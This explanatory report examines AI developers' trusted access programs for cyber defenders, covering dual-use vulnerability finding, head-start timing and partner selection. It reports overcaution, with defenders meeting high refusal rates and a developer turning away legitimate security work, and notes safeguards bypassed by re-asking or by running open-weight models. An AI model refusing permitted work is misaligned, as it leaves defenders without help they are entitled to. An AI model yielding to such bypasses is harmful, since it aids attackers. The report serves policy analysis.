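# Giving trusted defenders first access to powerful AI capabilities

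## What it means to share a defensive capability first

In a trusted access program, an AI developer gives vetted outsiders a model, or functions of a model, that the public does not get. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each opened at least one for cybersecurity because their newest models had become good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The developers expect attackers to have comparable models soon, so they want the people who look after browsers, hospitals and power grids to get access first and use the extra time to fix flaws.

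### One flaw, two uses

OpenBSD, an operating system used on firewalls and other machines, has a reputation as one of the hardest in the world to break into. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released, found a bug in OpenBSD's code that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used the bug to remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

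Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. This one was also a zero-day, meaning the software's makers did not know about it and so had had zero days to repair it. An exploit is a working method or program for using a vulnerability. The OpenBSD flaw took little work to turn into an exploit. Other flaws often take more, as a case from Google's Chrome browser shows.

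OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a model it trained for security research, to examine V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript in web pages. V8's compiler sometimes skipped a safety check when converting values to integers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a web page used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could treat the position as inside the list and skip the usual check for that as well. The page could then read and overwrite memory that belonged to something else. V8 confines such code to a walled-off region of memory, and getting out generally takes a second vulnerability, which the model found. Attackers call a sequence like this a chain, and Mythos Preview built one in the Linux kernel that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

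A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and OpenBSD's maintainers have issued one. But a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study a published patch to find the vulnerability in systems that haven't been updated. For this reason, people who find vulnerabilities usually practice coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the software's maker privately and publish only once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Anthropic did this with OpenBSD, and OpenAI did it with V8, which Google then fixed. For the many flaws that still had no fix in April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a text but from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. When Anthropic later reveals the details, outsiders can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them when it published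 the hash.

A criminal with the same model would search for flaws in the same way, but would tell nobody about a discovery and would keep the zero-day to use or sell. A capability that serves attackers and defenders alike is called dual-use. In software security, this overlap includes writing exploits as well as finding flaws. Defenders write exploits because a working exploit is the best proof that a suspected flaw is real and worth someone's time, so withholding exploits from everyone would hinder defenders too.

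The patched flaws are the firmest evidence of how well the models find vulnerabilities, because outsiders can examine them. One, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic also claimed to have found thousands of severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, but at launch outsiders mostly had to take its word for this. By the developers' own measurements, the models are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on practice hacking contests rose from 27% for GPT‑5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max that November. A year later, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), OpenAI's GPT‑6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in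 the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT‑5.6 Sol using the same testing system.

### Blocking misuse, and what it costs

Developers use two layers of safeguards to stop a model from helping criminals. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate automatic filters, called classifiers, that scan traffic and block what looks suspicious.

Defenders and attackers can send a model the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a maintainer about to write a patch or from a thief with stolen source code. The text doesn't show who is asking or whose code it is, so a filter that uses only the text will block defenders if it is strict enough to stop attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August 2026 many defenders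 were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for exploit chains, ways around logins and other advanced attack techniques. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with the outer filters switched off. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own and covers the most hazardous requests, so it does not represent a security team's everyday work. For such requests, nearly all the refusing happens inside the model, and lifting the filters alone changes very little.

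### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes another approach called differential access. The aim is to control who can use advanced AI capabilities in a way that helps defenders more than attackers. Under this approach, developers would restrict more dangerous capabilities more tightly, on a scale from active promotion to denial by default, but IAPS wants defenders to have an advantage over attackers at every point on that scale.

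Differential access takes into account both the harm bad users could do with a capability and the harm of leaving good users without it. A developer who considers only misuse will withhold a capability if the worst user could do alarming things with it. But restrictions don't reliably stop attackers, who can use an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that lags a little behind the best, or steal a better one. A capable state can also build its own. If the developer has withheld the capability from everyone, defenders will face attacks without having practiced with the tools that would have helped.

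Sharing a capability first also requires effort from the developer. A hospital with two overworked IT staff gains nothing from permission to use a model it can't afford or operate, so the developer has to actively bring the capability to such places. Developers have started to pledge resources for this. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to Project Glasswing, and in August 2026 it added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Credits for a developer's own product cost it less than their face value and tend to win customers, so these sums probably overstate what the developers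 are giving up.

The term draws on two older ideas. In a 2022 paper on differential technology development, Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors argued that societies should influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they protect against. Toby Shevlane's work on structured access, from the same year, described how a developer can keep a model on its own servers and let people use it remotely, under conditions, instead of publishing it.

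Differential access applies that concern with order to people, giving defenders the same technology earlier than others. The developers all describe this head start as temporary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls it a "defender's window", and Google's security vice president Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, calls it an "adaptation window". A developer controls only when the window opens. It closes when attackers get a comparable model, which could happen through a competitor, an open-weight release or theft, so no developer can promise its partners a closing date.

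### Three kinds of early access

AI developers give outsiders unreleased models for other reasons too, and their announcements do not always distinguish between them. When OpenAI first promised a trusted access program, in a December 2025 post, it also mentioned expert teams it had brought in to break through its safeguards and a private beta of Aardvark, a tool that scans code for flaws. Of these, only the trusted access program was early access for defense as this report uses the term.

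The teams attacking the safeguards were doing safety testing. Testers get access to a model to judge how dangerous it is and whether its safeguards hold. Government bodies do this too. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) mentions that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with the company on testing GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber before deployment. Even an excellent test of this kind can leave every hospital network as vulnerable as it was before.

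A private beta like Aardvark's is an ordinary commercial preview, even when the product is for security. The developer wants to know whether the product works and whether anyone will pay for it. It limits the number of users because the product is unfinished, whether or not it is dangerous.

Early access for defense succeeds when it makes somebody's systems harder to attack. As OpenAI puts it, "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." The effect of a three-month delay helps distinguish this kind of access from a preview or a safety test. A late preview costs the developer some revenue, and a late safety test delays the release, or should. Late access for defense uses up the defenders' head start, which cannot be recovered.

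Real arrangements mix the three. Dragos, which specializes in industrial equipment security, ran GPT‑6 Cyber in a mock power plant, where the model found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in software for managing the relays that protect a grid. OpenAI then adjusted the model's safeguards, according to ETV Bharat, so the same exercise served both defense and safety testing. Some arrangements also have commercial terms. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants by usage once the credits ran out, and Google tells applicants to its program to become Google Cloud customers first.

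An earlier case is harder to classify. In April 2025 Google offered Sec-Gemini v1, a security model, to selected institutions, researchers and NGOs. BetaNews' *Google launches Sec-Gemini v1 AI model to improve cybersecurity defense* (2025) lists the model's strengths as identifying threats, analyzing root causes and sorting vulnerabilities by urgency. These are mostly analysts' skills, of limited use to attackers, and the offer looks more like a research preview than a head start for defenders.

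### The programs so far

OpenAI opened the first of the 2026 programs, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed in April. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reproduces OpenAI's May 11 announcement of Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presents the program as a response to Glasswing that is more open but still restricted. Daybreak absorbed Trusted Access and added tools and partner companies. OpenAI's current page, *Daybreak*, calls the part that requires vetting Daybreak Access.

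Google came later, with a limited pilot announced in July (Google DeepMind, 2026). Its fuller *Fairwind Program* followed in September. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the current rules for that company's second scheme.

| Program | Developer | Start | Purpose | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | Open more capable or less restricted models to defenders who pass identity checks | Now within Daybreak |
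| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | April 7, 2026 | Find and fix flaws in critical software with Mythos Preview | Members move to the Cyber Verification Program, as announced October 6 |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic | Announced as upcoming April 7, 2026 | Let verified security professionals work with fewer blocks | Three tiers since October 6 |
| Daybreak | OpenAI | May 11, 2026 | Find, confirm and patch flaws, with models, tools and partners in one package | GPT‑6 Cyber for select customers since November 5 |
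| Pilot of 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google DeepMind | Announced July 21, 2026 | Give governments and trusted partners a head start on critical flaws | Fairwind offers the newer 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| Fairwind Program | Google (Flynn) | September 2, 2026 | The same, for governments, infrastructure operators and core technology platforms | More than 650 partners at launch |

All six concern cybersecurity, and other developers may run similar schemes with less publicity.

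The word "first" covers two different offers in this table. Glasswing gave a chosen group a model that nobody else had. The Cyber Verification Program, in its original form, loosened the safeguards on models that Anthropic also sold to the public. In the second case, the public may never get the same access. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of that class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. The public would then get the models' general abilities, and defenders would keep access to what the safeguards block. Since October, Anthropic has combined the two offers by including Mythos models in every tier of its verification program.

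OpenAI rated GPT‑6 Cyber "Critical" for cyber capability under its own risk framework, one level above GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's "High" rating, and so released it to select customers first. But the range of organizations that count as defenders has grown well beyond software companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry that is using Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure during a war.

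## Deciding whether defenders should get a capability first

A developer has to decide whether to restrict a new model at all before it picks partners or checks anyone's identity. It can release the model to everyone (Promote Access), let some people use it under conditions (Manage Access), or keep it from nearly everyone (Deny by Default). These names come from IAPS, which recommends choosing among the options based on how capable the model is, how well defenders could handle it, and what the developer wants them to achieve.

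### Three approaches and a scale

Promote Access suits models that add little to what attackers already have. The developer can publish the weights, and can also pay or train the defenders it most wants to reach. Under Manage Access, the developer sorts users into tiers. In IAPS's example, a maker of operating systems gets the model with minimal safeguards, and a small security firm gets a version that will write a demonstration exploit but won't plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets the ordinary product with its usual safeguards.

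Deny by Default is for models that could give a poorly funded hacker the abilities of a state, or exploit flaws so fast that coordinated disclosure no longer works. Even then, IAPS wants a few defenders to benefit. For instance, a government could keep the model in-house and use it to stage attacks on other organizations at their request, so that those organizations learn their weaknesses without having access to the model.

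To rate capability, IAPS borrows a scale from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

| Level | The model's skill is comparable to that of |
|---|---|
| 0 | Someone with no security skills |
| 1 | A technical person with little security knowledge, such as a software developer |
| 2 | An apprentice with one to three years in security |
| 3 | A practitioner with three to ten years |
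| 4 | An expert |
| 5 | A state with moderate resources |
| 6 | A state with ample resources |

A model gets a separate score in each area, such as finding flaws, writing malware or staying hidden inside a network, and the highest score guides the decision. A model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. This makes sense because an attacker will use the model for whatever it does best and get the other capabilities elsewhere.

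The rule can restrict many harmless abilities along with one dangerous skill. A developer can avoid this by blocking the dangerous skill and releasing the rest, which lowers the model's effective score. But the score can rise after release, because outsiders can add tools and supporting software that let the model complete attacks it couldn't complete alone.

IAPS uses skill as a stand-in for risk because real-world harm is much harder to forecast. The stand-in is weakest at the top of the scale, where the decision matters most. AISI's short test tasks stop at expert level, so they can't distinguish a 4 from a 6 on that scale. A score also doesn't reflect what attackers already have. An expert-level model is hardly worth restricting if criminals can download an equally capable one.

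### The head-start condition

Restricting a model gives defenders a useful head start only if they can finish repairs before attackers catch up. For any one flaw, the condition is:

*time until attackers have an equivalent > time to find + time to confirm + time to fix + time to install*

An equivalent is a model that attackers can use for the same attacks, including a public model whose safeguards they can bypass. A rival developer's model doesn't count if its safeguards prevent this use. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI ranks both among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. But attackers gained little from GPT‑5.5 as long as OpenAI's safeguards held.

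The condition can hold for some flaws and not others, because the later defenders find a flaw, the less time they have to repair it before the window ends. Subtracting the repair time from the window's end date gives the last date on which finding a flaw still helps.

### How long attackers have to wait

The best public measurements concern open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese models, GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro, with closed models released earlier. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM‑5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM‑5.2 got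 as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It trusts the network result less, because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also didn't tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underrated them slightly.

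A bigger problem with applying these numbers to Mythos Preview is that the closed models AISI used for comparison came out before the jump in April. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump. The first evidence on this came from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found K3 significantly below the newest closed models. K3 did beat GLM‑5.2, as The Decoder reported. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate that covers GLM‑5.3. The later evidence favors the longer end of AISI's range.

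Once an open-weight model catches up, its safeguards will hardly slow anyone down. AISI got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. CAISI found that GLM‑5.2 would help develop exploits, and noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards.

The only evidence of how soon closed rivals will catch up is a forecast. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its lead as large and temporary. Outsiders cannot estimate how soon a state might steal such a model or build its own in secret.

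### How long repairs take

Anthropic reported in May that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. The true average is probably longer, because this figure can include only patched flaws, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported to them. The usual 90-day disclosure deadline is a more cautious estimate.

Then users have to install the patch. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarizes the telecom company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which covers November 2024 to October 2025. The median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already under attack.

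The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, reports a shorter repair time than Verizon does. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days from detection to repair, but this appears to count each occurrence of a flaw separately, whereas Verizon measures the time until the flaw is fully patched. Abbasi also found that 35% of occurrences were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, and that about 9% stayed open with no repair expected.

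Repair times also depend on how many flaws people find. In Abbasi's data, the number of occurrences grew almost eightfold over four years while the median repair time stayed at nine days, so the backlog grew. When a program finds flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them, each one takes longer to get fixed. Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports for this reason.

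### Putting the dates together

Two weeks for a patch and 43 days for installation add up to 57 days. Using the 90-day deadline instead of two weeks gives 133 days. Neither total includes the time needed to find and confirm the flaw, so the table gives the date by which partners would need to have confirmed a flaw. The count starts on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its partners.

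| If attackers get an equivalent | Window closes | Days | Last useful date, 57-day repair | Last useful date, 133-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the release of Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 63 | April 13 | None |
| Four months after Mythos Preview (AISI's low figure) | August 7, 2026 | 122 | June 11 | None |
| Seven months after (AISI's high figure) | November 7, 2026 | 214 | September 11 | June 27 |
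| Six months after Anthropic's June forecast | December 2, 2026 | 239 | October 6 | July 22 |
| Twelve months after that forecast | June 2, 2027 | 421 | April 6, 2027 | January 20, 2027 |

The first row is the most pessimistic. Fable 5 is a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, but its protections pass risky cybersecurity and biology questions to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Its release would have ended the head start only if attackers had got past those protections immediately.

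In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated June 12, Anthropic said that the government had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. The company understood that the government acted because officials believed they had learned of a bypass. Anthropic couldn't comply without switching both models off for every customer, so defenders lost Mythos 5 too. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026). The public therefore had Fable 5 for three days in June and then again from about day 84.

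Repair speed matters about as much as the uncertainty over attackers. AISI's low and high figures differ by 92 days, and the fast and slow repairs differ by 76 days. A developer has little control over when a rival publishes a model, but it can pay people to check reports and write patches.

These dates are rough, because the sum adds an average to a median and about half the cases are still open 43 days after a patch. A browser that updates itself will be patched much sooner, and a power station controller that operators can rarely shut down will be patched much later. Anthropic conceded at the launch that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*), and no plausible window is that long. A head start can't protect everything, but it can still be worthwhile if partners use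 it to secure popular software that updates quickly.

### Were the withheld capabilities special?

If attackers already had an equivalent in April, the window was zero and restricting Mythos Preview achieved nothing. Fort comes closest to showing this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. His company, AISLE, sells a competing system for finding flaws and uses models from several developers. He gave the code around two of Anthropic's showcase flaws to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, in which data from the network overflows the space set aside for it. The smallest model costs 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that developers charge for.

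The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. It depends on what happens when a sequence number grows so large that it wraps around. Only one of the eight models worked out the full chain of reasoning, and Fort had also told them in the prompt to consider wraparound.

Fort acknowledges that his test was narrower than what Mythos Preview did. He had already picked out the right function, so the models didn't have to search an operating system for it. When a reader suggested trying the repaired FreeBSD code, most of the models still reported a flaw. Only one gave the right answer every time, and the others would soon overwhelm maintainers with false reports. Semgrep, another security company, gave models the files containing the two flaws and simply asked for vulnerabilities, and none found either one. AISLE then built a tool that searches whole codebases. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports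 that the tool repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using very small models. This supports Fort's argument that the surrounding software matters as much as the model, at least for simpler flaws.

The gap is wider for exploits. To take over a FreeBSD machine, Mythos Preview needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions but had room for about 304, so it split them across 15 requests. When Fort gave the small models the same problem, none suggested splitting the instructions, though several proposed other approaches that he didn't test. On ExploitBench, a test built from 41 past flaws in Chrome's V8, Mythos Preview gained full control using 16 to 18 of them, and GPT‑5.5 using one or two. Carnegie Mellon University developed the test with support from Anthropic.

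Results on real software vary too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, called Mythos a marketing stunt after its scan of curl found one minor flaw. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. These results are compatible because curl is small and other AI tools had already searched it for flaws, while a browser is very large.

Critics suspected from the start that restricting access was a sales tactic. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. Anthropic cites coordinated disclosure, which is a good reason for delay, but it means outsiders cannot check the biggest claims during the months when the company is deciding who gets access. The restriction did have commercial value, since Axios describes organizations spending two months lobbying Anthropic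 for access.

On this evidence, Mythos Preview's advantage in April was mostly in building exploits and searching large codebases unaided. Spotting many ordinary flaws was already cheap, and Anthropic says public models can find many of them. A single access decision for the whole model is therefore too coarse. A developer can promote flaw-finding to everyone and manage access to exploit-building, which is roughly what Anthropic did in May when it offered business customers a code scanner running on a public model.

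### The defenders who have to wait

Restricting access also leaves most defenders unprepared if attackers get a comparable model, a danger IAPS calls an "offensive overhang". Anthropic partly agrees. In June it had about 200 partners but thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access.

The usual reply is that most defenders benefit without using the model themselves. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, a hospital gets the fix through an update. Anthropic chose its June partners on this basis, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

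That works for flaws in shared software, but not for weaknesses in how an organization has set up its own network, which models have become much better at attacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test in which AISI built a well-protected imitation of a company network without planting a way in. OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra both broke in on every completed run. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every time.

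AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a router error gave the models a better starting point than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. Still, a bank or hospital has to test its own network to learn whether it would withstand an attack, and AI developers and government testers can't do that for it.

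The overhang therefore grows the longer a restriction lasts, and it grows fastest for organizations whose own networks are unusual. Wider access can help, but so can having a partner run the tests as a service. Older advice, such as requiring a second login step and keeping full logs, also helps against flaws nobody has found yet.

### What a patch gives away

Attackers can study published patches for hints about the flaws they fix, so a program that produces thousands of patches also gives attackers thousands of hints, which AI makes easier to use. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon warns that attackers using AI to rapidly weaponize known flaws could overwhelm security teams.

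Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before a patch was available. In 2018 it began 63 days after, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Popular statistics like these are weaker evidence of how quickly attackers turn patches into exploits than they seem, because an attack that comes before a patch can't have been copied from it. A negative average means that attackers are finding or buying many zero-days themselves, which is a reason for defenders to find those flaws first.

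Better evidence comes from attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint in 2025. At least two groups exploited a set of flaws in it before there was a patch, and three more did so afterwards. Rapid7, a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71. Neither the number of SharePoint groups nor Rapid7's count separates out attackers who worked from the patch, let alone those who used AI to do it.

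The objection does change the head-start condition. Once a patch is public, users must install it before the window ends or attackers turn the patch into an exploit, whichever comes first. The median installation time is 43 days, so many users will install it too late.

Leaving the flaw unpatched would be worse, because attackers with an equivalent model would eventually find it themselves. The head start is also the safest time to publish a patch, because attackers studying it have weaker models than they will have later. Developers should release fixes as early in the head start as they can, starting with software that updates automatically, and should spend money on getting users of other software to install them.

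### When to end the restriction

The clearest reason to stop restricting a capability is that attackers have it. From then on the restriction holds back only defenders, and IAPS suggests moving to Promote Access when open models match a developer's own. Regular outside tests like AISI's are the best way to notice this. Waiting for a rise in attacks would be slower, and the evidence would be harder to interpret. In late October 2026, a rush of critical flaws became known as "Black October", and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as a sign that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialize. The timing fits AISI's four-to-seven-month range, but successful defenders would also produce a surge of disclosures, and Lambert's best guess was that much of it reflected people hurrying to patch the internet.

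A developer can also release a model to the public earlier if its safeguards reliably block the dangerous capabilities. Anthropic made this its condition for a general release. On June 2 it said that it did not have strong enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It released Fable 5 on June 9. The company had been deliberately cautious, even turning away some legitimate security work, but a week is a short time for such a change, and the government intervened three days after the release. Outsiders should test the safeguards before a release because the developer profits from deciding that they work.

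The developer can keep access restricted while the makers of the most widely used software are still finding serious flaws and releasing fixes at a high rate. This is more practical than waiting until everyone has patched, which would make the restriction permanent because some systems never get patched. While access is restricted, the developer can admit more defenders in steps, as IAPS recommends, and set a public date for reviewing the remaining restrictions.

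All of this applies to a given level of capability rather than to a whole program. By December, OpenAI's newest models could do things that no model had done in AISI's earlier simulations. A developer might open Mythos-level abilities to everyone while keeping newer ones for partners. Defenders would then keep a lead even after each head start ended.

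## Choosing the partners

A developer that restricts a model has to choose its users from a very large field. IAPS recommends starting with a goal. The developer then lists the defenders who could reach that goal, drops those who couldn't keep the model safe, and ranks the rest by how well they could use the model and how much other people depend on them. The largest technology companies are obvious candidates and often do business with AI developers already. If a developer picks them before setting a goal, the goal tends to become whatever those companies already planned to do.

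### From a goal to a shortlist

To choose partners, the developer has to specify which software it wants to make safer and at what stage. "Make open-source software safer" is too broad a goal, since almost anyone who writes or studies code could help. Programmers and the companies that make their tools are useful partners for catching flaws while people are still writing the code, but clearing flaws out of code already in use takes researchers and organizations that scan many projects at once. IAPS also asks for a deadline and a measure of success, so the developer can later tell whether it chose well.

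A specific goal also shows which of the model's abilities the partners need. IAPS looked back at five attacks, or series of attacks, on infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. In all five, the main weakness was a misconfiguration, meaning a product set up in an unsafe way. In 2021, for example, attackers got into the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline through a remote login that required no second proof of identity. Software flaws contributed to only two of the five cases. Five illustrative cases can't establish a rate, but a developer that wants to protect water systems should at least ask whether their operators most need a model that excels at finding zero-days.

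Before ranking candidates, IAPS removes those that fail some basic conditions. A partner should have reasonable security, no history of malicious behavior or major regulatory violations, a way to oversee how its staff use the model, and a record of resolving past incidents. These conditions matter because every partner is a target for thieves, who could take over its account and get the model without breaking into the developer. Anthropic applied a similar rule in June 2026, when each new Glasswing organization had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

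### Maturity and criticality

IAPS ranks the remaining candidates on two scales, maturity and criticality. Maturity is how safely and effectively an organization can use a capability. It covers the organization's security and its capacity to adopt a new tool, which depends on having skilled staff and on whether the tool fits its existing systems. Criticality is how much others depend on the organization. A company can be critical because much of the world's software runs on its products, or because it supplies something people can't do without for long, such as electricity.

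Organizations that score high on both scales are keystone defenders. IAPS's examples include Apple, Microsoft, the large cloud companies and government cybersecurity agencies. Apple alone has about 2.35 billion devices in use, so one fix from the company can protect more people than thousands of separate efforts by its customers. These companies have strong reasons to adopt AI for security even without a special program, so early access mainly saves them time. IAPS thinks the time is worth saving because defenders who adopt AI at the ordinary pace often fall behind attackers.

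Power, water and transport operators often score high on criticality and low on maturity. Their equipment may be decades old and deliberately cut off from outside networks, and regulations can require extensive paperwork before anyone adds new technology to it. Many operators have no staff with AI expertise. IAPS therefore suggests looking beyond the operators to the companies that make their equipment, install it and monitor it for intruders.

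IAPS calls defenders with high maturity and low criticality "force multipliers". They include independent researchers, universities and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Few people depend on any one of them directly, but their work can protect software that millions use. They are hard to oversee because they are numerous and scattered, so IAPS expects them to be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities jump.

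IAPS would prioritize keystone defenders and low-maturity critical organizations, then force multipliers. This order is hard to reconcile with the basic conditions, because a utility that ranks near the top for criticality may be unable to meet them. The advice is consistent only if priority can mean something other than immediate, direct access to the model. A supplier can run the model for the utility, or the developer can first help the utility meet the conditions.

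### Four applicants for one program

Suppose a developer wants to make it harder, within six months, for an attacker to cut off one region's drinking water. Four imaginary candidates apply: the company that makes the operating system on the water utility's computers; the utility itself, which has 400,000 customers and two IT staff; an independent researcher who has spent years reporting flaws in industrial controllers; and a small firm that sells the utility its software for booking repair visits. Their scores, which run from 1 to 5, are also invented.

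| Applicant | Maturity | Criticality | Group | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system maker | 5 | 5 | Keystone defender | The full model with the fewest safeguards, for work on its own products |
| Regional water utility | 1 | 4 | Critical, low maturity | A supplier runs the model for it and helps with repairs |
| Independent researcher | 4 | 1 | Force multiplier | Flaw-finding and demonstration exploits, with extra logging |
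| Small software firm | 2 | 1 | None of the three | The public model with its usual safeguards |

The operating-system maker should get the most access, because it can search its own code for flaws, write a fix and send it to the utility and everyone else in an automatic update.

Full access would do little for the utility, because it can't rewrite the software in equipment it bought and its two IT staff can't check hundreds of reports. It would gain more from a supplier that used the model to look for remote logins exposed to the internet, or forgotten connections between the office network and the pumps, and then stayed to fix what it found.

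The researcher needs to write demonstration exploits, because a controller manufacturer may otherwise dismiss the report. That work doesn't include planning an attack on a particular water plant, so the program can keep blocking such planning. A lone researcher's account may also be easier to steal than a large company's, which justifies the extra logging.

The booking firm can use a public model to find many ordinary flaws in its code, and it gets the operating-system maker's fixes like everyone else. But if it sold the software that technicians use to log in remotely at 300 water utilities, its criticality would rise to 4 while its staff stayed the same, and it would need help as urgently as the utility does. Small products can matter a great deal, and *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) mentions an attack on LiteLLM, a software package that many AI agent systems rely on. The attackers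 slipped malicious code into it and stole login details from people who installed it.

A developer should also keep the maturity and criticality scores separate. One of IAPS's diagrams places defenders on a single axis by multiplying the two. In this example, the utility (1 × 4) and the researcher (4 × 1) both get 4, although the utility needs staff and the researcher needs fewer blocks.

The choice of partners also depends heavily on how the developer measures criticality. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped write IAPS's framework, distinguish between reach and consequences. Measuring reach by the number of customers a company serves favors cloud providers and security suppliers, while measuring consequences by the damage an attack would do favors operators of power, water and transport, and parts of the defense industry. They would also consider recovery time, since a power grid with good fail-safes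 may be back within hours while a damaged water plant could take days. A regional utility looks minor by reach but important by consequences, so the choice of measure may decide whether it gets help.

Neither scale directly measures how fast a partner's fixes reach users. If two software makers are equally critical, the developer should therefore start with the one whose product updates automatically.

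### Glasswing's invited partners

Anthropic chose Glasswing's first partners itself. Eleven outside organizations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to scan their own code and open-source projects. Anthropic said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers worldwide can target.

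Nearly all of the eleven are keystone defenders. A year earlier, IAPS had proposed a similar "rapid response force" of such organizations, which would use AI to find flaws in their own products. It gave Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples. JPMorganChase is the exception, since people depend on it for banking rather than software.

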